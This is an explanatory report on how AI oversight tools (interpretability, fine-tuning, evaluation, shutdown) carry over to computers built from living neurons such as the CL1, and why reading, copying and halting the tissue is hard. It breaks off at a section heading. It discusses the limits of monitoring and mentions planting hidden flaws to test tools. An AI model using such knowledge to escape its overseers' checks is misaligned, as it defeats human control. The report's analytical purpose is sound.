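# Alignment and Oversight of Computers Made from Living Neurons

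## How a living neural computer works, and what oversight tools assume

In a living neural computer, living neurons do part of the computation and ordinary electronics do the rest. The neurons sit on a chip, electrodes carry signals to and from them, and software on a conventional computer determines what the signals mean. The field grew out of neuroscience and has several names, including synthetic biological intelligence, organoid intelligence and wetware computing. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) dates the first prototype to 2000, when a laboratory connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. In the following years, other groups used cultured neurons to control a simulated creature, fly a simulated aircraft and move ink markers across paper at art exhibitions. Two companies now rent out living human neurons over the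 internet, and in August 2026 the medical school of the National University of Singapore showed visitors a data-centre rack that runs on them.

People who oversee artificial neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots and image recognition, depend on being able to read and change any number in the network, save a copy, run one test a thousand times from the same starting point, and switch the network off without losing it. It is far from clear how much of this is possible when the network is made of living cells. Hardly anyone has written about the alignment of living neural computers. Most of the evidence comes from neuroscientists and engineers who built these systems for other purposes, and applying their results to oversight usually requires an inference they did not make.

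### From skin cells to a network

*Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026) describes how researchers take ordinary human skin or blood cells and bathe them in chemical factors that return them to a *pluripotent* state, in which they can again become almost any type of cell. Other factors then make these stem cells develop into neurons. A *culture* is a set of neurons growing in a dish, usually as a flat layer on a chip. A *neural organoid* is a small three-dimensional tissue that reproduces some features of the brain and, according to Spichak, takes about a year to mature. Writers often blur the two terms (Spichak calls one well-known flat culture a "2D brain organoid"), so *tissue* is a useful neutral word for the living part of the system in either form.

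*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes in full how to grow flat cultures. The team, from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, made two kinds of neuron: cortical, the type in the brain's outer layer, and hippocampal, from a region important for memory. They froze the cortical cells after 30 days and the hippocampal cells after 40, and stored them in liquid nitrogen. For each new culture, they thawed a vial, checked that more than 90% of the cells were alive, and seeded 100,000 of each kind onto a chip with an adhesive coating. Some cultures contained only cortical cells. Some chips already held a layer of 70,000 astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain. After a week, the team added a drug for one day to stop the remaining cells from dividing. They then kept the chips at body temperature for 60 days, supplying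 fresh nutrient fluid three times a week, before giving the neurons a task.

Including the time before freezing, the cells grow for about three months before their first task. They form their own connections, without anyone specifying which neuron connects to which, and keep changing them afterwards.

### Electrodes and life support

A neuron signals with a *spike*, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. An *electrode array*, a grid of small contacts beneath the tissue, detects spikes from nearby cells and can also pass current into the tissue to trigger spikes.

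*CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program reads from and stimulates neurons on the CL1, the machine that Cortical Labs sells. The CL1 measures the voltage on 64 channels 25,000 times a second. When its detector finds a spike, the user's program receives the time and channel, and can also retrieve the three milliseconds of voltage around the spike. To stimulate the neurons, the program specifies the electrodes, current, duration and polarity. A typical pulse in the paper is 2 microamps in one direction for 200 microseconds, then the same in reverse. If the channels are idle, stimulation begins about a tenth of a millisecond after the request. The machine can record everything that crosses the electrodes, along with the software version in use.

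The electrodes record the neurons' activity only coarsely. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used a CL1 in which about 800,000 neurons shared 64 electrodes. Only 60 of these were usable, which left more than 13,000 neurons per working electrode. Hogan and colleagues add that the signal depends on the cell's distance from the contact, the density of the material in between, and the cell's maturity. They therefore put consistency ahead of absolute accuracy. They care less whether a pulse measures 1.1 or 1.2 microamps than whether it is identical in every trial. Their paper lists the timing and order of pulses among the things a programmer may rely on, and "deterministic biological responses" among those the system does not guarantee. A user can therefore repeat an input almost perfectly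 and still get a different output.

Tissue outside a body also needs life support. In Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, says the CL1's life support includes a waste filter, temperature control, gas mixing, and pumps to keep the fluid moving. Cortical Labs advertises that this keeps neurons alive for up to six months. But three of the four groups of cultures that Zhou and colleagues used lived in a CL1 that served only as a small incubator, and somebody changed the fluid by hand every day.

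### One turn of the closed loop

Most of the systems in question run as a *closed loop*, an arrangement in which the tissue's output changes its next input. (In *reservoir computing*, the main alternative, researchers use the network's complex response as it is and train only a simple readout on top of it.) Zhou and colleagues write one pass through the loop as three functions, one inside the other:

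yₜ = d(b(e(xₜ)))

Here t is the step number, xₜ is the information the task supplies at step t, and yₜ is the resulting output or action. The letters e, b and d stand for the encoder, the biological tissue and the decoder. For example, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues rented a CL1 and trained a single culture to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1.

The *encoder* is software that turns task information xₜ into stimulation uₜ = e(xₜ). The researchers shrank each image to a grid of four by four pixels and gave each pixel its own electrode. A pixel's brightness set the gaps between pulses in a short burst. The stimulation uₜ is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each electrode, a column for each moment, and a 1 wherever a pulse occurs.

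The tissue then turns the input uₜ into a recorded response, vₜ = b(uₜ; θₜ). This response is another table of electrodes against time, filled with voltages, which software usually reduces to a list of spikes. θₜ stands for the tissue's own parameters at step t, meaning everything about the cells that shapes their response, including the wiring, the strength of the connections and the chemistry. Zhou and colleagues give θ further subscripts to separate the tissue's parameters from those of the software. They describe θ as a "mathematical proxy", and nobody has measured it.

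The *decoder* is software that turns the recorded activity into an output, yₜ = d(vₜ). In the digit experiment, the researchers first showed the culture known digits without feedback, trained the decoder on the responses, and then froze it. In the most successful set-up, the decoder used the earliest spikes after the stimulus.

The last part is *feedback*, which is stimulation or chemicals that researchers give after a response so that later responses change. A metric scores the output, and a function r turns the score into a signal for the tissue. The culture received a regular 100-hertz pulse train for a tenth of a second after a right answer, and a slow 5-hertz train for four seconds after a wrong one. This choice of signals is based on the *free energy principle*, a theory that neural populations tend towards states that reduce uncertainty. Under this theory, a predictable signal should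 act as a reward.

What happens inside the tissue as a result goes into a further equation:

θₜ₊₁ = g(iₜ; θₜ)

The function g is the tissue's rule of change, and iₜ is whatever has just acted on it. According to Zhou and colleagues, iₜ can be the tissue's own last response, the feedback, or the empty set ∅, meaning nothing. The last possibility matters for oversight because it means that the parameters shift even when nobody stimulates the tissue. The team also states that b(u; θₜ) differs from b(u; θₜ₊₁), so the same stimulus acts on a slightly different system at each step. This capacity to change with activity and time is called *plasticity*, and unintended change in the responses is called *drift*.

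An artificial network in ordinary use has no such equation. Its parameters do not change after the last round of training. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of the Swiss company FinalSpark, draws the same contrast in his interview with Spichak. Zhou and colleagues hold their encoder and decoder fixed during a trial, so any change in behaviour has to come from the cells. Other builders may design their experiments differently.

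### The machines in use

DishBrain made the field famous. In 2022 Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs connected a flat culture of neurons to a simulation of the video game *Pong*, turned the positions of the ball and paddle into electrical signals, and reported that the neurons learned to play. The CL1 is its commercial successor. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* lists a price of $35,000, or $300 a week for remote use. Remote customers use the Cortical Cloud to send Python code to machines in Melbourne.

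Published neuron counts for the CL1 range from about 200,000 to 8 million. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues give about 800,000, as does TechRadar. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million neurons for a rack of twenty machines, which is also 800,000 each. For the same rack, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives roughly 200,000 per machine, which matches the number Zhou and colleagues seeded on their mixed chips. The survey by Schottlender and colleagues gives 8 million, but the same Dresden group gave 800,000 three months later, so the survey's figure is probably too high by a factor of ten. The true count seems to be between 200,000 and 800,000, depending on the recipe.

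FinalSpark's Neuroplatform uses organoids. It has four electrode arrays, each with room for four organoids, and eight electrodes per organoid. The same survey puts the tissue at 10,000 to a million neurons and its lifespan at two to twelve weeks, much shorter than the CL1's six months. Users can stimulate the tissue electrically and, to a limited degree, chemically. FinalSpark sells round-the-clock access to four organoids at a time and has stored more than 30 terabytes of recordings. Spichak reports that the company gave nine universities free access and connected the platform to a large language model, which runs experiments for researchers. Jordan judged the quality of that research to be similar to what people would have done with the same tools.

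The Singapore rack holds twenty CL1 units. NUS Medicine (2026) showed it to more than 80 guests on 6 August, and the school's neuroscientists supervise how the cells are grown. DayOne, the data-centre company funding the project, is exploring an expansion to as many as 1,000 units, subject to technical validation and regulatory approval. Melbourne already has a larger installation, with 120 units according to Nexithon Technologies.

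The commercial argument for living neural computers is that they use little electricity. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median draw of 22.7 watts per unit, which is very little for a computer. But this is the power needed to keep the tissue alive and connected. Nobody has published how much useful work the units do with it, and Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, pointed out that the Singapore announcement contained no energy figures.

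Living neural computers are used mostly for research. Scientists test how experimental drugs affect the way tissue learns, or study how connections between neurons change under stimulation. Earlier in 2026, a graduate student at a hackathon connected Cortical Labs' platform to the 1993 shooting game *DOOM*. Cortical Labs founder Hon Weng Chong names robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection as possible markets, but says the right uses still have to be found.

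Tissue can do only very simple tasks today. In the digit experiment, the best session reached 95.6% accuracy on two digits, where guessing would give 50%. With four classes, accuracy fell to 50.6%, against 25% for guessing. Those results come from one culture, and the 95.6% is the best of 55 sessions with variants of the most successful method. The decoder had already reached 91.9% before any feedback began. Small artificial networks have classified all ten digits almost without error for decades. Zhou and colleagues had cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid, a result more interesting as biology than as computing. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says the technology is years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips. Jordan is more hopeful, and told Spichak that in ten years biocomputers will be far more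 useful than today's quantum computers.

For now, overseeing these systems means checking that they stay reliable, for example that a drug test run on a culture means the same thing in its fourth month as in its first, or that a controller that worked yesterday still works. None of them is a capable agent that might escape control or deceive its operators. Oversight would be harder if living neural computers became capable, so it would be useful to know beforehand which existing safety tools work on them.

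### How people oversee an artificial network

*Alignment* is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. *Oversight* is the work of watching and testing the system to check its alignment, correcting it and, if necessary, stopping it. Oversight relies mainly on four tools.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a network. An artificial network has *weights*, numbers that fix how strongly each unit acts on the next. As it processes an input, it produces *activations*, the intermediate values at each unit. Researchers can record every activation. They may train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether the network is representing a sentence as false. A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some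 activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. This experiment depends on everything else staying exactly the same between the two runs.

Fine-tuning changes a trained network's behaviour by further training. Developers choose examples of good behaviour, or have people or other models rate the network's answers, and define a loss L, a number that is high when the network does badly. An algorithm called *backpropagation* then works out how much each weight contributed to the loss, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

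w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

In this rule, w is a weight, η is the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If the result is bad, the developers go back to the file they saved beforehand.

Evaluators test a model by giving it thousands of questions or simulated situations, including some designed to provoke bad behaviour. Testing does not change the weights, so the order of the tests does not matter, and several teams can work on identical copies at once. What they learn applies to every other copy with the same weights, so test results from before release are evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

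Shutdown is the simplest oversight tool. An operator ends the program and the network stops computing, though operators have to find and stop every running copy. The weights remain on disk, so investigators can restart the same system later and look for what went wrong.

These tools have limits even on artificial networks. Overseers can have access to billions of weights without understanding them, and networks that keep memories or keep learning during use are harder to test. But the tools work as well as they do because overseers can make five assumptions: that they can read the system's state, edit that state, copy the system, test it repeatedly and halt it.

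In a living neural computer, the encoder, the decoder and the feedback software are ordinary programs, so all five assumptions hold for them. The difficulty is with θₜ, the state of the tissue. What follows about the five assumptions is mostly an inference from Zhou and colleagues' formulas, which they did not write with oversight in mind.

1. Reading. The weights of an artificial network are a file, whereas θₜ is a symbol for things that nobody has listed. Overseers see vₜ, the part of the response that reaches the electrodes. Even a complete map of connection strengths might not be enough. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, cite work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a single human neuron.

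2. Editing. In Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, the FinalSpark team makes this contrast directly: new weights change an artificial network's responses at once, while living neurons call for entirely new methods. A designer can choose e, d and r. The tissue's parameters change only through g, and no one has written g down.

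3. Copying. A *snapshot* is a saved state from which someone can restore or copy a system exactly. Conventional computers make this easy because they keep memory apart from the processor. Neurons, as Patel and colleagues note, store and compute in the same cells, so there is no separate file to duplicate.

4. Repeated testing. A CL1 can deliver the same pulse twice, but by the second time θ has moved, and the first pulse may be part of the reason. Engineers have begun to plan around this. *CP²N²* (2026) presents control software that checks a culture's identity, health, calibration and recovery time before it lets a user in, and turns the user away or reschedules if the culture has drifted too far. So far its developers have run it only on simulators, without living tissue.

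5. Halting. When an operator stops the program, stimulation and decoding end at once. The tissue stays alive, keeps firing, and by the ∅ in the formula keeps changing. The operator could also cut off the life support, and whether that would wrong the tissue depends on whether it has *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It would certainly kill the cells, and with no snapshot there would be nothing to restart.

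## What can be read from living tissue

Neuroscientists cannot read the whole state of a living culture or rerun it exactly, as researchers can with an artificial network. Each method captures one part of the tissue's state, such as the spikes near an electrode or the wiring of a dead sample, and combining methods on the same cells is hard.

### How many neurons an electrode array picks up

Most groups that compute with neurons use electrode arrays. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) mentions optical and chemical alternatives, but says that methods with the necessary speed and resolution are mostly limited to standard drug-screening platforms.

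An electrode array can time a spike to a fraction of a millisecond, and a flat array does the cells little harm. Arrays usually miss the smaller voltage changes that determine whether a neuron will fire, and they don't measure connections between neurons directly. If neuron B often fires a few milliseconds after neuron A, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both.

The larger problem is that the CL1 has few channels relative to the number of neurons. Hogan and colleagues and Schottlender and colleagues both report 64 channels. That is one for every 12,500 neurons in a culture of 800,000, or one for every 3,125 in a culture of 200,000, the lowest published count.

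High-density arrays do better. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest commercial ones have 26,400 electrodes, spaced 17.5 micrometres apart. On a widely used chip of that size, however, users can record from only 1,024 electrodes at a time and have to choose which. An experimental chip can record from all of its 65,536 electrodes at once.

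| Array | Electrodes | Recorded at once | Neurons per channel in a culture of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1 | 64 | 64 | 12,500 |
| Commercial high-density array | 26,400 | 1,024 | about 780 |
| Experimental chip | 65,536 | 65,536 | about 12 |

The estimate in the last row is too optimistic, because on a dense array several electrodes pick up the same neuron. When engineers placed a mouse retina on the experimental chip, more than 34,000 electrodes detected spikes, but the software traced these signals to only about 1,700 neurons. The comparison is rough because a retina is a different tissue from a culture, but 1,700 neurons out of 800,000 would be about 0.2%.

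Many of the neurons may also be out of reach of any flat array. According to Schottlender and colleagues, the CL1's array covers 8 square millimetres. If all 800,000 neurons lay above it in a single layer, each would have 10 square micrometres of space, but a cell body 10 micrometres across takes up nearly 80. Most of the neurons must therefore lie on top of others or outside the array. The active neurons may also be unevenly spread. In later experiments, the same researchers found that activity had become concentrated in one small region of the array, and the culture's accuracy fell.

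Even the signals that electrodes detect aren't always saved. Sixty-four channels at 25,000 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, produce 3.2 megabytes a second, or about 276 gigabytes a day. Cortical Labs leaves the raw voltages out of recordings made by packaged applications unless users switch them on. Someone investigating a problem afterward might therefore find only the list of detected spikes.

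Organoids are harder still, since a flat array records only from the patch of tissue that touches it. Shao and colleagues describe arrays whose electrodes stick up and reach 40 to 100 micrometres into the tissue. For a sphere of radius R, the share of the volume below height h is h²(3R − h)/4R³. An organoid half a millimetre across, resting on a full bed of such electrodes, would have between 2% and 10% of its volume within their reach. (Real organoids flatten a little where they rest, so the true share may be somewhat higher.)

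Implanted probes go deeper but can damage the tissue. Some teams wrap the organoid in a soft shell or basket of electrodes, which records from its surface. Others let the organoid grow around a mesh. A flexible mesh looks the most useful for oversight because it can record from inside the tissue throughout its development, but builders have to insert it before the organoid matures. An earlier, rigid mesh had 61 electrodes, about as many as the CL1.

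### Imaging, pipettes and electron microscopes

Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes. In *calcium imaging*, researchers add a dye, or a gene for a protein, that glows more brightly as calcium rises, and then film the tissue. They can follow thousands of neurons and see where each one is. But the glow takes tenths of a second to fade, so several quick spikes blur into one flash. In *voltage imaging*, the glow follows voltage instead of calcium. It shows individual spikes and sometimes the smaller voltage changes between them, but the camera has to run much faster and needs more light, which limits the number of cells and the length of a session.

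For a *patch clamp* recording, an experimenter seals a tiny glass pipette onto a single cell. Hogan and colleagues treat this as the only stable "ground truth" available for living neurons. With two pipettes, the experimenter can trigger a spike in one neuron and measure how much the voltage changes in another, which is the closest anyone comes to reading a weight. A whole culture can't be measured this way, because 800,000 neurons form about 640 billion ordered pairs, which would take 1.2 million years at one minute per pair. Most pairs have no connection, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do.

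An electron microscope can show which neurons connect. Researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into very thin slices, photograph each slice and trace the cells across slices. By 2025 teams had mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons, and roughly a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The size of a *synapse*, the junction where one neuron signals to another, roughly indicates the connection's strength. Preserving the tissue kills it, so the map describes a system that no longer runs.

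Typical figures for these methods are as follows.

| Method | Neurons at once | Speed | Depth | Damage | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat electrode array | A few to about 2,000 | 25,000 samples a second on the CL1 | The layer in contact | Little | Spikes; connections only by inference |
| Calcium imaging | Hundreds to thousands | Tens of frames a second | A few hundred micrometres | Light harms cells over time | Blurred spikes |
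| Voltage imaging | Tens to hundreds | About 1,000 frames a second | Usually near the surface | Light harms cells sooner | Spikes and some smaller changes |
| Patch clamp | One to about a dozen | Tens of thousands of samples a second | Where a pipette can reach | Usually kills the cell within hours | Spikes, smaller changes, strength of a few connections |
| Electron microscopy | All in the sample | Months to years for a large sample | The whole sample | Kills the tissue | Connections and rough strengths; no spikes |

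No method in the table measures both the activity and the connection strengths of a whole living culture. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) recommends that builders publish their interface's channel count, sampling rate, spatial coverage, latency and noise level, because these determine which neural activity anyone can observe. The recommendation is for engineering purposes, but an overseer would need the same information to know what a recording could have missed.

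### Interpretability methods and their nearest equivalents

**Probes** carry over best. The decoder in the handwritten-digit experiment was already a probe, since it predicted from the culture's activity which digit the researchers had shown. Its score depends a good deal on how it reads the spikes. When Schottlender and colleagues encoded brightness as the rate of pulses, their best result without feedback was 85.9% with a decoder that counted spikes in short time windows, and 67.2% with one that used the earliest spikes. The comparison isn't clean, because they ran only three sessions with one and seven with the other, and the settings varied. Still, a low score may result from the choice of probe. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the tissue as a whole uses the information, because each pulse directly excites the cells next to its electrode, and a probe could succeed just by detecting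 which electrodes had been active.

**Ablation** means removing part of a network to see what changes. In an artificial network, researchers set a unit's activation to zero and then restore it. In tissue, they can kill single cells with a laser, block a type of receptor with a drug, or add a light-sensitive protein that silences neurons. Drugs are the simplest option for cultures and can show which receptors a behaviour depends on. But a drug in the fluid reaches every cell, so researchers learn little about where in the network the behaviour arises. A laser is precise, but the cells it kills can't be restored. The surviving cells may also take over the lost function, making an important cell look unnecessary.

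**Causal intervention** is more demanding because it needs two runs that are identical except for the intervention. The nearest equivalent in living tissue is to stimulate selected neurons while recording from others. Shao and colleagues cite work that achieved precise control of cultured hippocampal networks by combining light-sensitive proteins with an electrode array. Such experiments can show that exciting one group of cells changes the response of another, but they can't reproduce an exact pattern of activity across the culture. Electrical stimulation also briefly swamps the recording just as the first responses begin.

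Without identical runs, experimenters have to compare averages. Suppose the response varies between trials with standard deviation σ, and the intervention shifts it by δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

trials in each condition. A shift of half a standard deviation takes 64 trials with the intervention and 64 without. In an artificial network, one of each is enough. At one trial every five seconds, the experiment takes about eleven minutes, which doesn't sound bad. But Shao and colleagues describe cortical cultures in which new stimuli, repeated at just that rate, altered the strength of connections. The measurements themselves may change the thing being measured.

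**Feature dictionaries** address the problem that a single unit in an artificial network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations a as a sum of patterns:

a ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a pattern, or *feature*, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. Neuroscientists have long used related methods to find groups of cells that fire together, in both cultures and brains.

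But a dictionary needs many examples, often millions of them. In the digit experiment, 1,000 images took about three hours, followed by three hours of rest. At that pace, a million responses would take 250 days, longer than the CL1's advertised limit of six months. A dictionary of 64 channels would also describe patterns across the electrodes, and each electrode may mix the signals of many cells.

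**Circuit tracing** follows the influence of one feature on the next, from input to output. The nearest equivalent for tissue combines a map of connections with recordings of activity. According to Shao and colleagues, high-density arrays pick up the faint signals of axons, the fibres that carry spikes, and researchers can use them to study transmission across single synapses. Following a longer path is much harder, because the array must record every neuron on it. If an array could distinguish 1,700 of 800,000 neurons, and connections ran at random, it would record both neurons in about one connection in 220,000. The real share would be higher because neighbouring neurons connect more often than distant ones, but a path of several steps would almost certainly pass through unrecorded cells.

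### A chip with nothing hidden

All five methods suffer from missing data, but better instruments may not solve the problem. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested what neuroscientists could learn if they had all the data. It treated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and of early games machines, as if it were a brain.

Another team had already removed the casing from such a chip, photographed the circuits and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. From this map they built a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, nearly 500 times the raw output of a CL1. Jonas and Kording ran three games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. They then applied standard neuroscience methods and could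 check the answers, because engineers know exactly how the chip works.

They began by removing each transistor in turn to see whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games and not others, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game needed while starting up and another did not. A researcher might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

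Next they looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular image. They found some that varied strongly, but the circuit diagram shows that these have no direct role in setting the brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

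*Granger causality*, a method that counts X as a cause of Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y, gave mixed results. It correctly identified some influences between parts of the chip, such as that of the registers, which hold numbers, on the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, much as a feature dictionary would. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the patterns didn't reveal how the chip processes information. Overall, the results "stayed well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding".

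The most obvious reply is that a brain isn't a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording accept this and advise caution about generalising, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain. The chip has only one type of transistor, is far smaller, and behaves the same way every time.

Another objection is that starting a video game uses too many functions at once. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" largely concedes the point, and says that ablation would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Experimenters who work with cultures can choose a simple task, but that doesn't guarantee that the tissue uses only one function to perform it.

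A critic could also say that the methods were old and that Jonas and Kording applied them naively. They use the word "naïve" themselves, and suggest that newer techniques might do better. They propose that neuroscientists develop methods on chips, where they can check the answers, before relying on them to study brains.

The objection most relevant to oversight concerns Jonas and Kording's standard of success, which was the kind of explanation an electrical engineering student could give. An overseer might be content with a reliable warning sign, and the clock and memory signals show that standard methods can find variables that matter. But the overseer would lack a way to tell these variables from the "Donkey Kong transistor", which Jonas and Kording could do because they had the circuit diagram.

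### Models that predict the tissue

If nobody can open up the tissue, perhaps researchers could train an artificial network to imitate it and study the network instead. Patel and colleagues describe a network that imitates a single human neuron. When the modellers took out the effects of one type of receptor, called NMDA, the network needed only one hidden layer instead of five to eight, so much of the neuron's complexity comes from that receptor. Other networks, trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice, can predict how thousands of neurons will respond to new videos. Some researchers have used such networks to design images that should strongly excite a chosen neuron, then confirmed in living animals that they did.

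With a similar model of a culture, overseers could apply every interpretability tool to the model and return to the tissue only to check the most important findings. Current software for the CL1 doesn't include such a model. Cortical Labs provides a simulator that either generates random spikes or replays an earlier recording, and warns users that its data do not respond to stimulation. A replay reproduces the recording exactly, but it can't show what the culture would have done with a different input. Barros and colleagues say that no single computational model fully captures the behaviour of living networks, and that these networks remain only partly predictable.

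Even an accurate model wouldn't necessarily explain how the tissue works. On the chip, Granger causality, which relies on prediction, failed to detect a real influence. More generally, many different networks can produce the same activity on 64 channels, so a model can match every recording and still work differently from the tissue. Zhou and colleagues describe the tissue's transformation of its input as non-invertible, meaning that information is lost and a response can't be traced back to a unique cause.

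Prediction is enough for some purposes. An overseer could compare the model's forecast with the culture's real activity and stop the task when the two diverge. This would warn the overseer that something had changed but wouldn't identify the change. The model would be least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

### Missing data and missing theory

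Kording, one of the two chip researchers, argued in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011) that advances in molecular biology might shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. That hasn't happened yet for living neural computers. We still lack data on which neurons fired before a wrong answer, which cells they connect to and how strong those connections are. Better arrays and microscopes would help with all three. A way to measure how each synapse turns an incoming signal into an outgoing one would also help, since even a perfect wiring diagram doesn't show this.

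Other questions would remain even with perfect instruments. Nobody has a general method for deciding which groups of neurons work as a unit, or whether a rhythm contributes to the computation. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a much simpler system and still couldn't recover its organisation with the methods they tried. Measuring more of θ, the state of the tissue, would not show which parts matter for a given behaviour.

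Artificial networks are also hard to understand. In 2017 Jonas and Kording called artificial networks more complex than image classifiers "completely opaque", and although interpretability has advanced since then, nobody has a full account of how a large model works, even with full access to its internals. So it is wrong to contrast a transparent artificial network with an opaque living one.

Access to an artificial network's weights is useful even when the network is poorly understood. If one team proposes an explanation of the network, another can download the same weights, repeat the experiment exactly and show that the explanation is wrong. Developers can compare the weights before and after an update, or check whether two copies are identical, without understanding either. Researchers can also test their tools by training a hidden flaw into a network and seeing whether the tools find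 it. Explanations of living tissue are harder both to produce and to refute.

The last of these tests might have a partial equivalent. Kagan and colleagues describe cultures in which tiny structures or patterned coatings control where neurons settle and grow. Engineers could try to build very small networks this way, with at least the main connections known in advance, and check whether a method recovers them. Such networks would be far simpler than the culture in a CL1, and the strengths of their connections would still be unknown. But a method that failed on them would be unlikely to work on 800,000 neurons.

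## Training tissue without access to its weights

An overseer with a complete map of a culture's connections still could not set their strengths directly. Developers who dislike an artificial network's behaviour can fine-tune its weights, but researchers working with living neurons have to send them pulses or chemicals and hope that the cells rewire themselves in a useful way.

### Why gradients stop at the electrodes

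Fine-tuning relies on the gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes with each weight. In a living neural computer, the gradient would be a product of three factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂v · ∂v/∂θ

A programmer knows how the loss depends on the output y and, if the decoder is a smooth function, how y depends on the recorded activity v. The programmer doesn't know ∂v/∂θ, which describes how the recording would change if one synapse became slightly stronger. Calculating it requires a formula for the tissue, which nobody has. Experimenters can't measure it one synapse at a time either, because they can't adjust a chosen synapse by a chosen amount. For the same reason, they couldn't apply the gradient even if they had it. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), which surveys ways to build neural networks out of physical materials, describes direct credit assignment in living cells (working out how much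 each connection contributed to a result) as "largely out of reach".

Without the gradient, developers lose a useful guarantee. For a small step η,

L(w − η∇L) ≈ L(w) − η‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the list of gradients for all the weights. The squared term can't be negative, so a small enough step never makes the loss on the training examples worse. Tissue changes by its own rule, g, and L doesn't appear in that rule. Feedback may improve the behaviour or spoil it, and experimenters find out which by testing.

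Researchers do control the stimulation, and they have tried several ways of training tissue with it. They can stimulate the tissue until it does what they want and then stop, follow good and bad responses with different patterns of pulses, or try many patterns and keep those that seem to help.

The main experiments so far have used electricity, but experimenters could also train tissue with chemicals. In a brain, certain neurons release dopamine when an outcome is better than expected, which helps to strengthen recently active synapses. A culture of cortical neurons lacks this circuit, but an experimenter can supply the dopamine. FinalSpark's platform holds it in the fluid in an inactive form and frees it with ultraviolet light. The experimenter can time the release well but can't control which synapses change, because the dopamine reaches every cell in the area. The experimenter also still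 needs software to determine what counts as success.

### Stopping the stimulus after a correct response

In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom described an experiment on cultured rat neurons in *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons*. They stimulated one place in the network and waited for neurons at another place to fire within a set time. When the neurons did so often enough, the stimulation stopped. As *Learning by stimulation avoidance* recounts, the desired response was rare at first, but after several rounds the networks gave it quickly and reliably. In a control without feedback, the number of pulses the networks needed didn't fall.

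Other laboratories found the result hard to reproduce. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, repeated the procedure for longer. They picked an electrode that responded to about one pulse in ten, and sent a pulse every three to five seconds until it had responded to at least two of the last ten pulses or ten minutes had passed. Then they paused for five minutes and began again.

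Of 16 attempts, six failed before producing usable results, either because the team found no suitable electrode or because the network's response faded. Five of the remaining ten showed a clear but uneven learning curve. The number of pulses fell for about 14 rounds, rose again around round 20, and then settled at a low level. Shahaf and Marom had reported only the first 10 to 12 rounds, so they would have missed the rise. Three experiments started at a low level and stayed there, and two fluctuated without a trend. The three that started low are hard to interpret because the target was easy to hit by luck. An electrode that responds to one pulse in ten on average will respond to two or more out of ten about 26% of the time.

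Le Feber and colleagues also measured changes elsewhere in the network. They estimated the strength of connections between pairs of electrodes from how often activity at one followed activity at the other. After about five hours of training meant to alter one response, 65% of the connections that had persisted throughout had changed significantly, compared with 35% after a similar period of random stimulation and 34% after no stimulation. Some became stronger and others weaker, and the average strength stayed about the same. These widespread changes occurred even in the cultures that failed to learn.

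### Pong, and the argument over sentience

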